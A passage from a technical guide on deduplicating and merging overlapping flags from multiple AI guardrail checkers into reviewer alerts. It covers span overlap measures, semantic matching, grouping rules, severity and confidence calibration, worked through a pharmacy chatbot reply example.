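| NeMo Guardrails | One blocking rail, or a status for each rail | Left to the operator |
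| Amazon Bedrock | Separate findings, with an overall action in one interface | Left to the operator |
| OpenAI's library | One result, or a list of all results | Left to the operator |
| LlamaFirewall | One decision, reason and score | No rule in the usage guide |
| Guardrails AI's library | An exception, withheld text, a request for a new answer or a corrected text | Merges corrections and requests |
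| llmshieldr | One action, a risk score and a list of findings | Counts some overlapping findings once |

Guardrails AI merges validators' corrections when an application streams a reply, displaying it while the model is still writing. Validators need different amounts of text before they can judge it, so they can't simply pass a corrected version from one to the next. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails*, one validator replaces a name and a place with placeholders and another changes capital letters to lower case. The library compares their versions and produces a text with both changes.

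The method is weakest where corrections overlap, and Guardrails AI warns that it can "mangle output" in such cases. This could happen to the pharmacy reply if the personal-data detector replaced the name and the number with two placeholders while the privacy judge replaced all of "Jane Doe (555-0142)" with "The customer". Both corrections would affect the same part of the sentence, so the merged text might contain pieces of each. A correction to the dose would cause less trouble because it affects a different part.

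llmshieldr merges findings to keep duplicates from inflating its risk score. If findings overlap in the text and have the same source, risk category and action, only the strongest counts. This would help if two of its pattern rules matched the same phone number and both called for redaction.

Merging only overlapping flags from the same source would leave all six pharmacy flags separate if each of the five checkers counted as its own source. Flags A and B have the same source, but their spans don't overlap. Flag C overlaps with both but comes from the privacy judge. The three flags about the dose also overlap, but each comes from a different checker.

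## How can overlapping flags be found by character position?

An operator could drop llmshieldr's same-source condition and merge any flags whose spans overlap. For the pharmacy reply, the reviewer might then get between one and six alerts, depending on how the operator measures overlap and treats a flag that covers the entire reply.

### Measures of overlap

If one span runs from s₁ to e₁ and another from s₂ to e₂, they share min(e₁, e₂) − max(s₁, s₂) characters, or zero if the result is negative. Flags A (0 to 8) and C (0 to 19) share 8 − 0 = 8 characters. For A and B (10 to 18), the result is 8 − 10 = −2, so they share none.

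An operator can turn this number into a rule in several ways:

| Measure | Definition | A and C | E and F | D and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | At least one shared character | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Containment | Shared characters divided by the length of the shorter span | 8/8 = 1 | 18/18 = 1 | 18/18 = 1 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Shared characters divided by all characters that either span covers | 8/19 = 0.42 | 18/24 = 0.75 | 18/54 = 0.33 |

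Containment gives the top score whenever one span lies inside another, even if one is a word and the other a page. IoU reaches 1 only when the spans are identical, so a difference in length lowers the score.

IoU penalizes small boundary differences more heavily in short spans. If two checkers each mark eight characters of the same phone number, but one starts and ends three characters later, the spans share five of the eleven characters they cover together, for an IoU of 0.45. The same offset between two 100-character spans gives 97/103, or 0.94.

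### Sorting, sweeping and grouping

A program can find all overlaps in one pass through the reply:

1. Sort the flags by start position, and by end position where the starts are equal.
2. Take the flags in that order and keep a list of "open" flags, those whose spans have not yet ended.
3. At each new flag, remove from the list every flag that ends at or before the new flag's start.
4. Compare the new flag with each flag still on the list. Link the two if their overlap meets the threshold, then add the new flag to the list.
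5. After the last flag, put all flags that a chain of links connects into one group. Each group becomes one alert.

For the pharmacy reply, the order is A, C, D, B, F, E. When the program reaches B at character 10, A has ended at 8, so the program compares B only with C and D. When it reaches F at character 29, only D is still open. The program makes eight comparisons instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair. The saving is trivial here but useful for a long transcript with hundreds of flags.

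Step 5 can put two flags in the same alert even if they have no characters in common. A and B don't overlap, but both can link to C, which covers the name and the number. A stricter rule that required every pair in a group to overlap could never put A and B in the same alert. However, chains also allow a single long span to connect unrelated flags.

### The pharmacy reply at different thresholds

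In the pharmacy reply, D is that long span, covering all 54 characters. E and F have an IoU of 0.75, while D and E have an IoU of 0.44. A and B each score 0.42 with C. C and D score 0.35, although one concerns the disclosure and the other concerns the dose. The remaining overlaps all involve D and have lower scores.

| Minimum IoU for a link | Groups | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap, or up to 0.35 | ABCDEF | 1 |
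| 0.36 to 0.42 | ABC, DEF | 2 |
| 0.43 to 0.44 | A, B, C, DEF | 4 |
| 0.45 to 0.75 | A, B, C, D, EF | 5 |
| Above 0.75 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |

If flags are merged whenever they overlap at all, the reviewer gets a single alert for two problems, and might correct the dose and close the alert without dealing with the phone number. An overlap threshold of 0.5 removes only one of the six alerts. Only a threshold between about 0.36 and 0.42 produces the correct two alerts.

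An operator could not rely on that range for other replies. If the assistant had added "Hope this helps!" at the end, D would cover 71 characters. The IoU would fall to 0.34 for D and E and to 0.27 for C and D, so the threshold would have to be between about 0.27 and 0.34. This range does not overlap the old one, so no single threshold works for both versions, even though the added sentence is unrelated to either problem.

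For some replies, no threshold works. If the customer's name were Alexandra Papadopoulos, the privacy judge's span would grow to 33 characters and the reply to 68. B and C, which belong together, would score 0.24, while C and D, which don't, would score 0.49. Any threshold low enough to link the first pair would also link the second.

Both failures come from D, whose IoU with any other flag depends on the length of the reply. The medical-advice classifier never located the dose, and the system filled in 0 to 54 only because it needed a span. It is better to record such a flag without a position. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) made a similar distinction in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, where raters highlighted the toxic parts of online comments. If a whole comment was toxic, the raters ticked a box instead of highlighting text.

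Without D, the sweep gives the groups ABC and EF whether the merging rule is any overlap, containment or an IoU threshold of up to 0.42. The program then has to match D to a group by its meaning. It should exclude flags by checker, not by length, because a checker that does locate problems could correctly mark an entire short reply such as "Take 8 g."

### What redaction tools do with overlapping spans

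Tools that remove personal data have dealt with overlapping spans for years, so their rules are an obvious model. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* documents the rules for the part of Presidio that replaces personal data with placeholders. Philterd's *Disambiguation* explains similar rules in its redaction program, Philter. Protegrity's *Handling Overlapping Conflicts* covers a data discovery tool that was in private preview in August 2025.

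| Case | Presidio | Philter | Protegrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical spans | Higher score wins, ties are arbitrary | Surrounding words adjust the confidence scores, which help decide | Higher score wins, then the first |
| One span inside another | Longer span wins | Longer span wins | Longer span wins |
| Partial overlap | Replaces both, one after the other | Usually the higher confidence wins, then the first | One label that combines both |

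Presidio keeps the longer span even if its score is lower. Philter does too, but first discards every span below the operator's confidence threshold. In Philterd's example, one filter marks "Washington" as a name and another marks "Washington State University" as an organisation, and Philter redacts the whole phrase. If the organisation span's score were below the threshold, Philter would redact only "Washington".

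Microsoft's Presidio documentation illustrates partial overlap with the sentence "I'm George Washington Square Park." One detector finds a person, "George Washington", and another finds a location, "Washington Square Park", which the documentation calls "Washington State Park", presumably by mistake. Presidio replaces the two with adjacent placeholders, one for a person and one for a location. The spans run from 4 to 21 and from 11 to 33, so they share 10 of the 29 characters they cover together, giving an IoU of 0.34.

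The code in Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer API Reference* also merges overlapping spans of the same type before it resolves conflicts. The merged span covers both originals and takes the higher of their two scores. After resolving conflicts, the code joins neighbouring items of the same type if only spaces separate them. An optional setting trims partial overlaps by removing the shared characters from the lower-scoring item.

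All these rules determine which characters to hide and what label to replace them with, not how many problems a reply has. The George Washington sentence probably contains one name that two detectors flagged differently. Presidio can insert two placeholders without harm because all the sensitive text is gone, but a reviewer's queue would have two alerts where one was enough.

The longest-span rule can also remove a problem from the record. If the operator ran all six pharmacy flags through Presidio's rules, with a different label for each checker, only D would remain, because its span contains the other five. Replacing the entire reply would protect the customer, but the record would mention only medical advice, so nobody would learn of the disclosure.

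Without D, the rule would keep C and E, which is the right number of alerts, but only because of where the spans lie. If the privacy judge had marked everything from "Jane Doe" to "a day" as health information about a named person, its span would have contained both remaining dose flags, and the rule would have discarded them. An operator who applies these rules to alerts should therefore use them only to choose which words to highlight, and keep every original flag attached to the alert. Protegrity's combined label, "PHONE_NUMBER&SSN" in its example, comes closer to what a reviewer needs because it preserves both readings.

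### How positions go wrong

Positions can be compared only if all checkers count the same units in the same text from the same starting point. Some checkers count bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, "é" takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. If the customer were called José Doe, a checker that counted bytes would place the phone number at 11 to 19 instead of 10 to 18. The IoU with the correct span would still be 0.78, so an operator who tested only in English might not notice the error. In a Chinese reply, characters 100 to 110 would be roughly bytes 300 to 330, so a flag counted in bytes would not overlap a flag counted in characters on the same words.

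Others count tokens, which are words or parts of words. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a study of toxic comments in code reviews, marks toxic passages with lists of token numbers, such as 7, 8, 9. Pavlopoulos and colleagues use similar lists of character positions. In their example "Youre an idiot.", the insult occupies positions 9 to 13. A program that read 7, 8, 9 as character positions in this sentence would mark the "n" of "an", a space and the first letter of "idiot". The character lists also include the last character's position, whereas the convention used for the pharmacy reply would give the span as 9 to 14.

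Checkers may also clean up the text before scanning it. If the reply had two asterisks on each side of "Jane Doe" to make the name bold, a checker that strips formatting would report the dose's position as four characters too early.

Streaming can cause larger errors. Suppose the application sends the pharmacy reply to the checkers in two pieces, and the second begins with "can take". A checker that starts counting again at 0 would report the dose at 9 to 33. The program has to add 20, the length of the first piece, to get the correct position of 29 to 53. If it doesn't, the dose appears to overlap the phone number, and any-overlap matching merges the two problems even without D.

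When an earlier checker masks text, it also shifts the positions. The operator can avoid this by running all checkers on the original reply, or by storing a version number with each flag and converting the positions between versions.

A quick check catches most of these errors. Each flag includes the words it refers to and their position, and before comparing flags, the program confirms that the words are at that position. If they aren't, it searches for them. If it finds them nowhere or more than once, it treats the flag as having no position.

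Quoting is also a sensible way to get positions from a judge, since language models are unreliable at counting characters. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to locate false statements in model-written answers about images. The team that led in three of the four languages had its models put marks around the doubtful passages, then converted the marks into character positions.

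Spans in roughly the right place can still start or end at the wrong character. *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) found that about 90% of the marked spans in the toxic-comment data matched word boundaries exactly. The rest included stray spaces, single characters and words without their first letter. The team trimmed the spaces, deleted the single characters and extended incomplete words to the left.

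Trimming and extending the flagged spans before comparing them would help. Deleting single-character flags would be risky, because the error in "8 g of paracetamol" could be a single digit. If a checker correctly marked only the "8", its flag would be lost.

### How closely people and systems agree on spans

Even with correct counting, people who mark the same text often disagree about where a problem begins and ends. In the toxic-comment study, agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 on a first set of 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 on larger samples. A kappa of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports 0.55 for toxic spans on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Its annotators tended to mark either individual words or the entire sentence.

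The systems in the 2021 competition had to identify the characters that most raters had marked. The best system scored 70.8% on F1, which combines precision and recall, counted here in characters. For a single text, that F1 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.55. A list of toxic words scored 65%, which suggests that much of the task was finding insults such as "stupid" and "idiot". A false claim can rarely be identified by a single word, so agreement on factual errors is likely to be lower.

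More recent work on false claims supports this. For the SHROOM-Visions competition, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the errors in each of 20,000 answers about images, in four languages. Their paper, *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reports an average IoU of 0.42 between two annotators on answers that a model had selected as likely to contain errors. That figure partly reflects disagreement about whether an answer had an error at all, not only about where the error began and ended. The paper cites earlier studies, including one on the 2025 competition Mu-SHROOM, that also found disagreement about where such spans begin and end.

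In one of their examples, a model claims in French that the black sheep in a picture is grazing. The first annotator marked four fragments, the second two longer stretches and the third the whole answer of 168 characters, and all of them chose the label "invention". Comparing all the characters each annotator marked gives IoUs of 0.54, 0.58 and 0.66 for the three pairs of annotators, which looks like reasonable agreement. But a merging program compares individual flags, and no two of the seven spans have an IoU above 0.41. If the spans came from three checkers, a threshold of 0.5 would produce seven alerts about one claim, while merging any flags that overlap would produce one.

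The instructions called for the minimum number of characters that would need to change, so clear guidance doesn't prevent such differences. Separate checkers usually share no instructions.

Automatic systems do no better. The best in SHROOM-Visions averaged an IoU of 0.51 against the annotators' marks, counting a character as marked if at least one annotator had chosen it. Vázquez and colleagues point out that the score doesn't properly capture when systems mark nothing. Depending on the language, annotators marked no errors in 15.5% to 25.5% of the test answers, but systems marked none in 31% to 46%. A system earned full credit for correctly marking nothing, so the average overlap on answers with errors may well be lower than 0.51.

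These results come from studies of insults and image descriptions, none of which tested merging guardrail flags. But they suggest that a threshold of 0.5 is too strict for flags from different checkers, since two careful people often fall short of it. For checkers that locate problems, any overlap or containment is a better starting point, provided the operator tests it on replies with several problems close together.

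Requiring the labels to match as well would bring back many of the repeated flags, because checkers from different vendors don't share a list of categories. Even in the data from Mickus and colleagues, where the annotators had only five error types to choose from and had all read the same definitions, the average IoU fell from 0.42 to 0.31 when the types also had to match.

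## How can overlapping flags be found by meaning?

Text positions can't show whether flag D overlaps with another flag, because flag D marks no particular words. They can also miss an overlap when a reply repeats an error. Suppose a long answer recommends 8 g of paracetamol a day in its first sentence and "sixteen 500 mg tablets" in its last. If one checker flags the first sentence and another flags the last, the flagged spans share no characters, but both flags concern the same wrong dose.

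A program can match overlapping flags by looking up their categories in a table, measuring how similar their descriptions are, or using a language model to check whether they describe the same fault. Looking up a table takes almost no computing power, and running a language model takes the most.

### Mapping categories

A category table translates each checker's labels into a shared list. For the pharmacy reply, it might look like this:

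| Checker's label | Shared category | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| NAME, PHONE | Disclosure | A, B |
| Privacy violation | Disclosure | C |
| Medical advice | Medical harm | D |
| Unsupported claim | None | E |
| Self-harm instructions | Self-harm | F |

The table groups A, B and C but leaves D, E and F separate. E has no shared category because "unsupported claim" describes what is wrong with a statement, not the harm it could do. An unsupported claim can concern a dose, a price or someone's criminal record. The operator could combine medical harm and self-harm into one category, but a flag on a wrong dose would then match a flag on a remark that encourages suicide elsewhere in the reply.

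Degrees of similarity avoid this all-or-nothing choice. *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (Valdes and Skinner, 2001) used them to combine alerts from different intrusion detectors. One detector reported a scan as "mscan", while another recognised only the general type, "portsweep". Valdes and Skinner therefore compared alerts by broad class of attack, using a table of similarities between 14 classes that they set by judgement on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe and a connection violation score 0.8, while a privilege violation and a connection violation score 0.1. Some vague classes are moderately similar to most others, so a vague label doesn't rule out a match. An operator could likewise make "unsupported claim" moderately similar to most other flags.

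The class is only one of the features they compare. Others include the attacker's address, the target and the time. If Sⱼ is the similarity of two alerts on feature j, and Eⱼ is how strongly that feature should match if the alerts are related, the overall similarity is:

ΣEⱼSⱼ / ΣEⱼ

The sums include only features that both alerts have, so a flag without a position can still be compared. For D and E, suppose the categories have a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5, and the descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 1. Their overall similarity is (0.3 + 0.8) / 1.5, or 0.73. The operator can also set a minimum similarity for any feature, and a pair that falls below it cannot match, however similar the other features are.

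Each new alert joins the most similar existing group if the similarity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise starts a new group. Each group keeps the identifiers of its alerts so that an analyst can still open the originals. In three weeks of live traffic, the method reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 groups, an 86% reduction, although the paper's summary claims a live reduction of only one-half to two-thirds. Neither figure measures how many merges were correct.

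Standardising other details as well as the category can catch more repeats. *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (Paukstys, 2026) describes a pipeline in which four commercial language models read the documentation of 68 public collections of physiological data and proposed rules for detecting events such as seizures. The pipeline standardised each rule's sensor type, time window and general form before comparing it with others, so four differently worded rules about stillness after a burst of movement could become one. Deduplication kept 649 of 695 candidate rules, and consolidation across the collections left 436. Deduplication removed so few partly because the pipeline had already matched rules across models, counting 256 of the 695 candidates as found by all four.

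The human curator used agreement between the models as a guide to where to look, but not to decide which rules to keep. Deduplication kept 93.0% of the rules that all four models had found and 94.9% of those that only one had found. This is weak evidence about the value of agreement, since nearly every rule was kept and a kept rule isn't necessarily correct. There was only one curator, and Paukstys withheld the rules and prompts, so outsiders cannot check the merges. But the same policy makes sense for guardrails. Agreement between checkers can affect which alert a reviewer opens first, while a flag from a single checker stays in the queue.

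### Comparing descriptions

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Real embeddings are much longer. For example, one of OpenAI's models produces 3,072 numbers per text.

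Schneider, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity-Based Clustering of Findings From Security Testing Tools*, studied a problem close to that of guardrails, in which several tools inspect the same software and report the same weakness in different words. They compared ways to group the reports by meaning and published a set of reports grouped by hand.

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings on a larger scale, with more than 300,000 software crashes from 50 known bugs in 14 programs. Its method averaged 98% purity and 94% inverse purity. Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group, so wrong merges lower it. Inverse purity is the share of crashes in the largest group for their bug, so missed merges lower it. A tool that merged only crashes with identical traces (records of what the program was doing when it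 failed) had the same purity but 69% inverse purity. Embeddings therefore found many more repeats, with no more wrong merges on average.

They did worse on xmllint, a program whose eight bugs produce very similar traces. With two of the three embedding models, all the crashes ended up in one group. Purity was still 79%, because one bug had caused 79% of the crashes. A developer who opened one crash from that group would have missed at least seven bugs. An operator who tests a merging method should therefore also count how many distinct problems the method hides.

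Embeddings can also miss connections between differently worded flags. E's reason might be "The source documents do not support this dose", while F's might be "The text encourages self-harm". Rewriting both in a standard form, such as "The reply recommends 8 g of paracetamol a day", would bring their embeddings closer. *The LLM-Augmented Clustering for Customer Support Ticket Triage* (Priti Sagar, 2026) found that such rewriting improved the groups more than any other step. The alert should also keep the original reason, because the rewritten text is a model's interpretation.

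Some checkers return only a category and a score. In that case, the program can use the category's definition and the marked words. For D, it should use only the definition, since D covers the whole reply.

### Asking a language model

A language model can compare two flags in the context of the reply, but the result depends heavily on the question it is asked. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how AI companions describe themselves, tested three questions on the same 15 pairs of very similar entries. When asked whether the entries were "about the same underlying theme", the model merged all 15 pairs. It merged one pair when the question counted different subject matter as a difference, and six with the final version of the question.

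A more concrete test is whether one fix would resolve both flags. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which compares automatic findings with faults that experts had corrected, treats two descriptions as the same problem if fixing one would also fix the other or make it irrelevant. Guardrails need a narrower test, because deleting the reply would resolve every flag at once. A better question is, "If someone corrected the mistake behind one flag wherever it appears, and changed nothing else, would that also resolve the other flag?"

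Correcting the dose would resolve D, E and F, so all three pairs match. It would also resolve the flags on "8 g" and "sixteen 500 mg tablets" in the longer answer. It would not remove the phone number, so D, E and F do not match the disclosure flags.

Among the disclosure flags, removing the name and the number to resolve C would also resolve A and B. Removing only the name would leave the number, so A and B don't match each other. Both match C if the test counts two flags as a match when fixing either one resolves the other.

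The same question separates flags that share a topic but concern different harms. Suppose the assistant writes, "You can take 8 g of paracetamol a day. Your neighbour Jane Doe takes it for her back pain." One flag reports a dangerous dose of paracetamol, and the other reports that the reply reveals Jane Doe's use of it. Their embeddings may be similar because both descriptions mention the drug. But correcting the dose would not protect Jane Doe's privacy, so a reviewer needs two alerts.

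A category table would also separate these two flags, but not if the second sentence claimed that heavy drinking is safe with paracetamol, because both flags would then concern medical harm. The question about the fix would still separate them.

Tests on software faults suggest that models are good at judging whether two findings match. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether findings matched known vulnerabilities. Two security researchers agreed with each other on all 50 findings, and the model agreed with them on 48, missing a match in the other two. But in *Where the Evidence Lives*, agreement between human coders was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.02 on 100 pairs. Flags about doses and phone numbers are probably more like the software findings, while flags about tone or bias may be more like the pairs in *Where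 the Evidence Lives*.

Matching flags is also a different task from checking whether they are true. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models for both tasks. The models' votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when judging whether a review had found an error planted by the researchers, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 when judging whether other criticisms were valid. Matching was easier partly because the models had a list of the planted errors, which a guardrail doesn't have. Still, an operator should use matching only to decide whether two flags concern the same mistake, and leave the reviewer to decide whether the mistake is real.

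### From pairs to groups

After matching pairs of flags, a program still has to form groups. Single linkage, which the sweep by position also uses, puts two flags in the same group if any chain of matches connects them. Complete linkage is stricter and requires every pair in a group to match.

As with positions, only single linkage keeps A, B and C together, but it can also link separate problems. If a seventh checker reported "unsafe advice to a named customer", a model might match that flag to both the dose and the disclosure, and all seven flags would end up in one alert.

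The six pharmacy flags form 15 pairs. Six pairs concern the same problem and nine combine a dose flag with a disclosure flag. Suppose a matcher finds 90% of the true matches and wrongly matches 2% of the other pairs, and its errors are independent:

| Rule | Chance of the two correct groups | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 79% | One alert for both problems |
| Complete linkage | At most 53% | Repeated alerts |

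Single linkage keeps a group of three flags together if at least two of its three pairs match, which happens 97% of the time. However, it also merges the two problems if any of the nine mixed pairs is wrongly matched, which has a 17% chance of happening. Complete linkage keeps both groups together only if all six true pairs match, and the probability of that is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

Single linkage is not automatically better, because a wrong merge can hide a problem, whereas a repeated alert wastes a reviewer's time. A reasonable compromise is to group flags by single linkage and then ask the model whether each group contains one mistake or several. For the pharmacy reply, this takes at most two more questions.

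A vague flag can also belong to more than one problem. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that look for security weaknesses, first lets a finding match several known faults, because some descriptions are too general to identify just one. It then pairs each finding with at most one fault to get a reliable count. A reviewer's queue doesn't need that pairing, so if a reply contained two medical errors, the program could attach D to both alerts without merging them.

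### Evidence from alerts and tickets

The most detailed results for merging alerts by meaning come from cloud computing, where one failure can set off hundreds of alerts. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented the COLA system in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems*. They used about 500,000 alerts from the first half of 2023 and about 3,000 documents in which engineers had recorded the likely causes and effects of each type of alert.

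COLA first calculates how often two alerts occur close together in time and how closely the affected services are connected. If this evidence is strong enough, it links the alerts. Otherwise, a language model reads summaries of the documents and decides whether the alerts have the same cause. On three test sets, precision and recall over pairs of alerts were 89% to 92% and 88% to 94%, respectively.

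Clustering alerts by embeddings of their titles reached a precision of only 17% to 23%. Alerts with the same cause can have very different titles, such as a low voltage on a storage drive and a fall in the number of successful database connections. The scoring also penalised clusters heavily because Kuang and colleagues converted each cluster into pairs, so one stray alert in a group of ten made 18 of the 90 ordered pairs wrong.

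The language model needed extra training to help much. Without that training, COLA's F1 was 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for the system with no language model. The training raised F1 to between 0.90 and 0.93.

More recent models can do well without such training, at least on detailed reports. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, compared bugs reported by AI agents with bugs that developers later fixed. A low-compute filter kept only pairs with sufficiently strong overlap in lines of code, similarity in embeddings or overlap in terms. It kept 2.7% of 17,177 pairs, including all 67 that experts had matched. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged whether fixing the cause of one bug would fix the other. Over five runs, precision averaged 98.8% and recall 97.6%.

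These results are not directly comparable with COLA's, and 67 matches is a small sample. The bug reports also contained a description, a code excerpt and line numbers, whereas a guardrail flag may contain only a category and a score.

Other successors to COLA have focused on tickets and summaries. *LLM-Augmented Ticket Aggregation for Low-cost Mobile OS Defect Resolution* (Sun, Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract the distinguishing details of tickets from people testing a phone operating system, then clusters the tickets. The system was used at a company on more than 200,000 tickets, and the team reports that engineers sorted them 3.78 times faster. The speedup doesn't show that the tickets were grouped correctly. *AlertGuardian* (2026) uses language models to summarise cloud alerts.

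### Choosing a threshold from labelled pairs

A similarity threshold that works for one method can be useless for another. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), which compares scientific hypotheses, uses a cosine threshold of 0.25 for a method based on shared words and 0.77 for embeddings. The 0.77 threshold was set so that the embeddings would match about as many pairs as the other methods did, which doesn't show that the matches are correct.

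To check that, an operator needs pairs with known answers. Two people should independently label pairs of flags from real replies as the same problem or different problems. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before any threshold can be meaningful. The operator then calculates the similarity of each pair and counts the errors at several thresholds. Here is an invented example with 80 pairs that concern the same problem and 120 that don't:

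| Threshold | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Missed matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 76 | 30 | 4 | 72% | 95% |
| 0.70 | 68 | 8 | 12 | 89% | 85% |
| 0.80 | 48 | 1 | 32 | 98% | 60% |

0.70 is the best of the three, with 20 errors, when wrong and missed matches count equally. If a wrong match counts ten times as much as a missed one, 0.80 is best, with a weighted error total of 42 compared with 92 at 0.70.

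Herter and colleagues preferred fewer groups when several solutions were similarly good, partly because a bug that developers overlook will probably turn up again in later testing. An operator cannot count on this, because if the disclosure of Jane Doe's number is merged into an alert about her dose and missed, there may be no later flag to reveal it. A guardrail should therefore use a stricter threshold for merging flags and accept more repeated alerts.

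The operator should test the threshold on replies that were not used to choose it. All pairs from one reply must stay in the same set, either for choosing the threshold or for testing it, because they share flags and wording. If none of 100 pairs of flags about different problems matches, the true rate of wrong matches could still be about 3%. The operator should repeat the test after any change to a checker or the embedding model.

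### Combining position and meaning

COLA's cheap first step can only accept a match, while the filter in *PROBE* can only reject one. Guardrails can use both kinds of step and leave the uncertain pairs to a language model:

| Evidence about two flags in the same reply | Action |
|---|---|
| Their spans overlap and their shared categories agree | Link them |
| Their spans don't overlap, their descriptions differ and their categories are not closely related | Keep them apart |
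| The evidence is mixed, or a position is missing and the categories could be related | Ask a language model |

Two flags shouldn't be linked just because their spans overlap, since one long span can cover two problems. A shared category shouldn't be enough either, because a reply can give wrong doses for two medicines. The rule for linking flags should be strict, since the model never examines the linked pairs separately. The rule for keeping flags apart can be looser, because a mistake there only produces a repeated flag.

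In the pharmacy reply, C overlaps with A and B and shares their category, so the program links all three without a language model. The model then compares D with E, D with F, and E with F, and should match all three pairs. The nine pairs that combine a dose flag with a disclosure flag stay separate, and the reviewer gets two alerts.

With only 15 pairs in a reply, an operator could skip the embeddings and send every uncertain pair to the model. The matching can happen after the system has blocked or released the reply, so it needn't delay the customer. Embeddings are more useful for long transcripts. A transcript with 200 flags has 19,900 pairs, and a filter that passed 2.7% of them, as in *PROBE*, would leave about 540 for the model.

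## How should the severity of a merged alert be set?

A merged alert should take the highest severity among its flags, and the system should calculate its confidence separately. In the pharmacy case, flags D, E and F now form one alert about the dose. Suppose the operator rates a dangerous dose as high severity and self-harm instructions as critical. The merged alert is therefore critical. Its confidence is harder to set. If the three flags have confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, common rules for combining them give results from 0.53 to 0.92.

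### Why one number is not enough

Multiplying an alert's severity by its confidence estimates the average harm per alert, which helps an operator sort a long queue but not choose a response. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, a disclosed phone number with a severity of 2 and a confidence of 0.9 would score 1.8, and so would a possible self-harm instruction with a severity of 9 and a confidence of 0.2. Software can mask the phone number automatically, but a person should read the reply that may contain the self-harm instruction.

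Severity levels are usually ranks, so averaging them makes little sense. The average of "low" and "critical" might be "medium", which describes neither flag. Taking the highest level avoids this, provided all flags use the same scale. Vendors' scales differ, so the operator should assign severities from one table, based on the shared categories.

Giving a merged alert the highest severity can still mislead if the alert also shows the combined confidence. Only F flags self-harm, with a confidence of 0.3. An alert marked "critical, 92%" would pair F's severity with a confidence that comes mostly from D and E. Giving a separate confidence for each level would be more accurate, such as 0.3 for "critical" and the combined figure for "high or above".

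### Making scores comparable

Before combining confidences, the operator has to make sure that a given confidence means the same thing for every checker. A checker is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70 of every 100 flags with a confidence of 0.7 concern a real problem. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If half of a checker's flags have a confidence of 0.9 but are right only 70% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the error is 10%.

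In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this error for nine safety classifiers. On model replies, the classifiers' average errors ranged from 11% to 28%, and the classifiers tended to be overconfident. One classifier's error was 15% on one set of replies and 53% on another. The original Llama Guard's error ranged from 11% to 49% depending on which chat model had written the replies, so an operator who changes the assistant's model should also recalibrate the checkers.

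Temperature scaling corrects a score p by converting it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), dividing by a constant T and converting the result back to a probability. The operator picks the T that best fits a set of texts with known labels. Hu did this for six general-purpose models and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best T was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a score of 0.90 from OLMo becomes 0.69, while a score of 0.99 from Llama becomes 0.62. The correction never changes the order of one checker's scores, but here it reverses the order of two scores from different checkers. Without the correction, a rule that takes the highest score would have chosen the less reliable score.

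Temperature scaling can't correct every checker's scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a safety classifier that returns only a label with one that reasons before its verdict. The label-only classifier had a calibration error of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning classifier gave 99.8% of texts a score of practically 0 or 1, so temperature scaling had almost nothing to adjust. For such a checker, an operator can ignore the scores and use the measured precision of the checker's flags as the confidence for each flag.

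Calibration on a public test set may not carry over to real replies, because test sets often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. Suppose 70% of the items that score 0.7 on such a set are harmful, but only 2% of the assistant's replies are. If the harmful and harmless replies otherwise resemble the test items, a reply that scores 0.7 has only about a 4.5% chance of being harmful. Operators should therefore calibrate on their own traffic.

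The people who label the calibration data also need to agree on what counts as a correct flag. F's self-harm label is doubtful, but the words it marks contain a real error. The alert's overall confidence should reflect the chance of a real error, while the confidence for "critical" should reflect the chance that the self-harm label is correct. For simplicity, the examples use 0.3 for both.

### Six rules on the same flags

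The table applies six rules to three sets of calibrated confidences. The first set has flags D, E and F, the second has three equally weak flags, and the third has one strong flag and two very low scores.

| Rule | Calculation | 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | The largest confidence | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | Sum divided by the number of checkers | 0.53 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
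| Weighted average | The second checker counts three times | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
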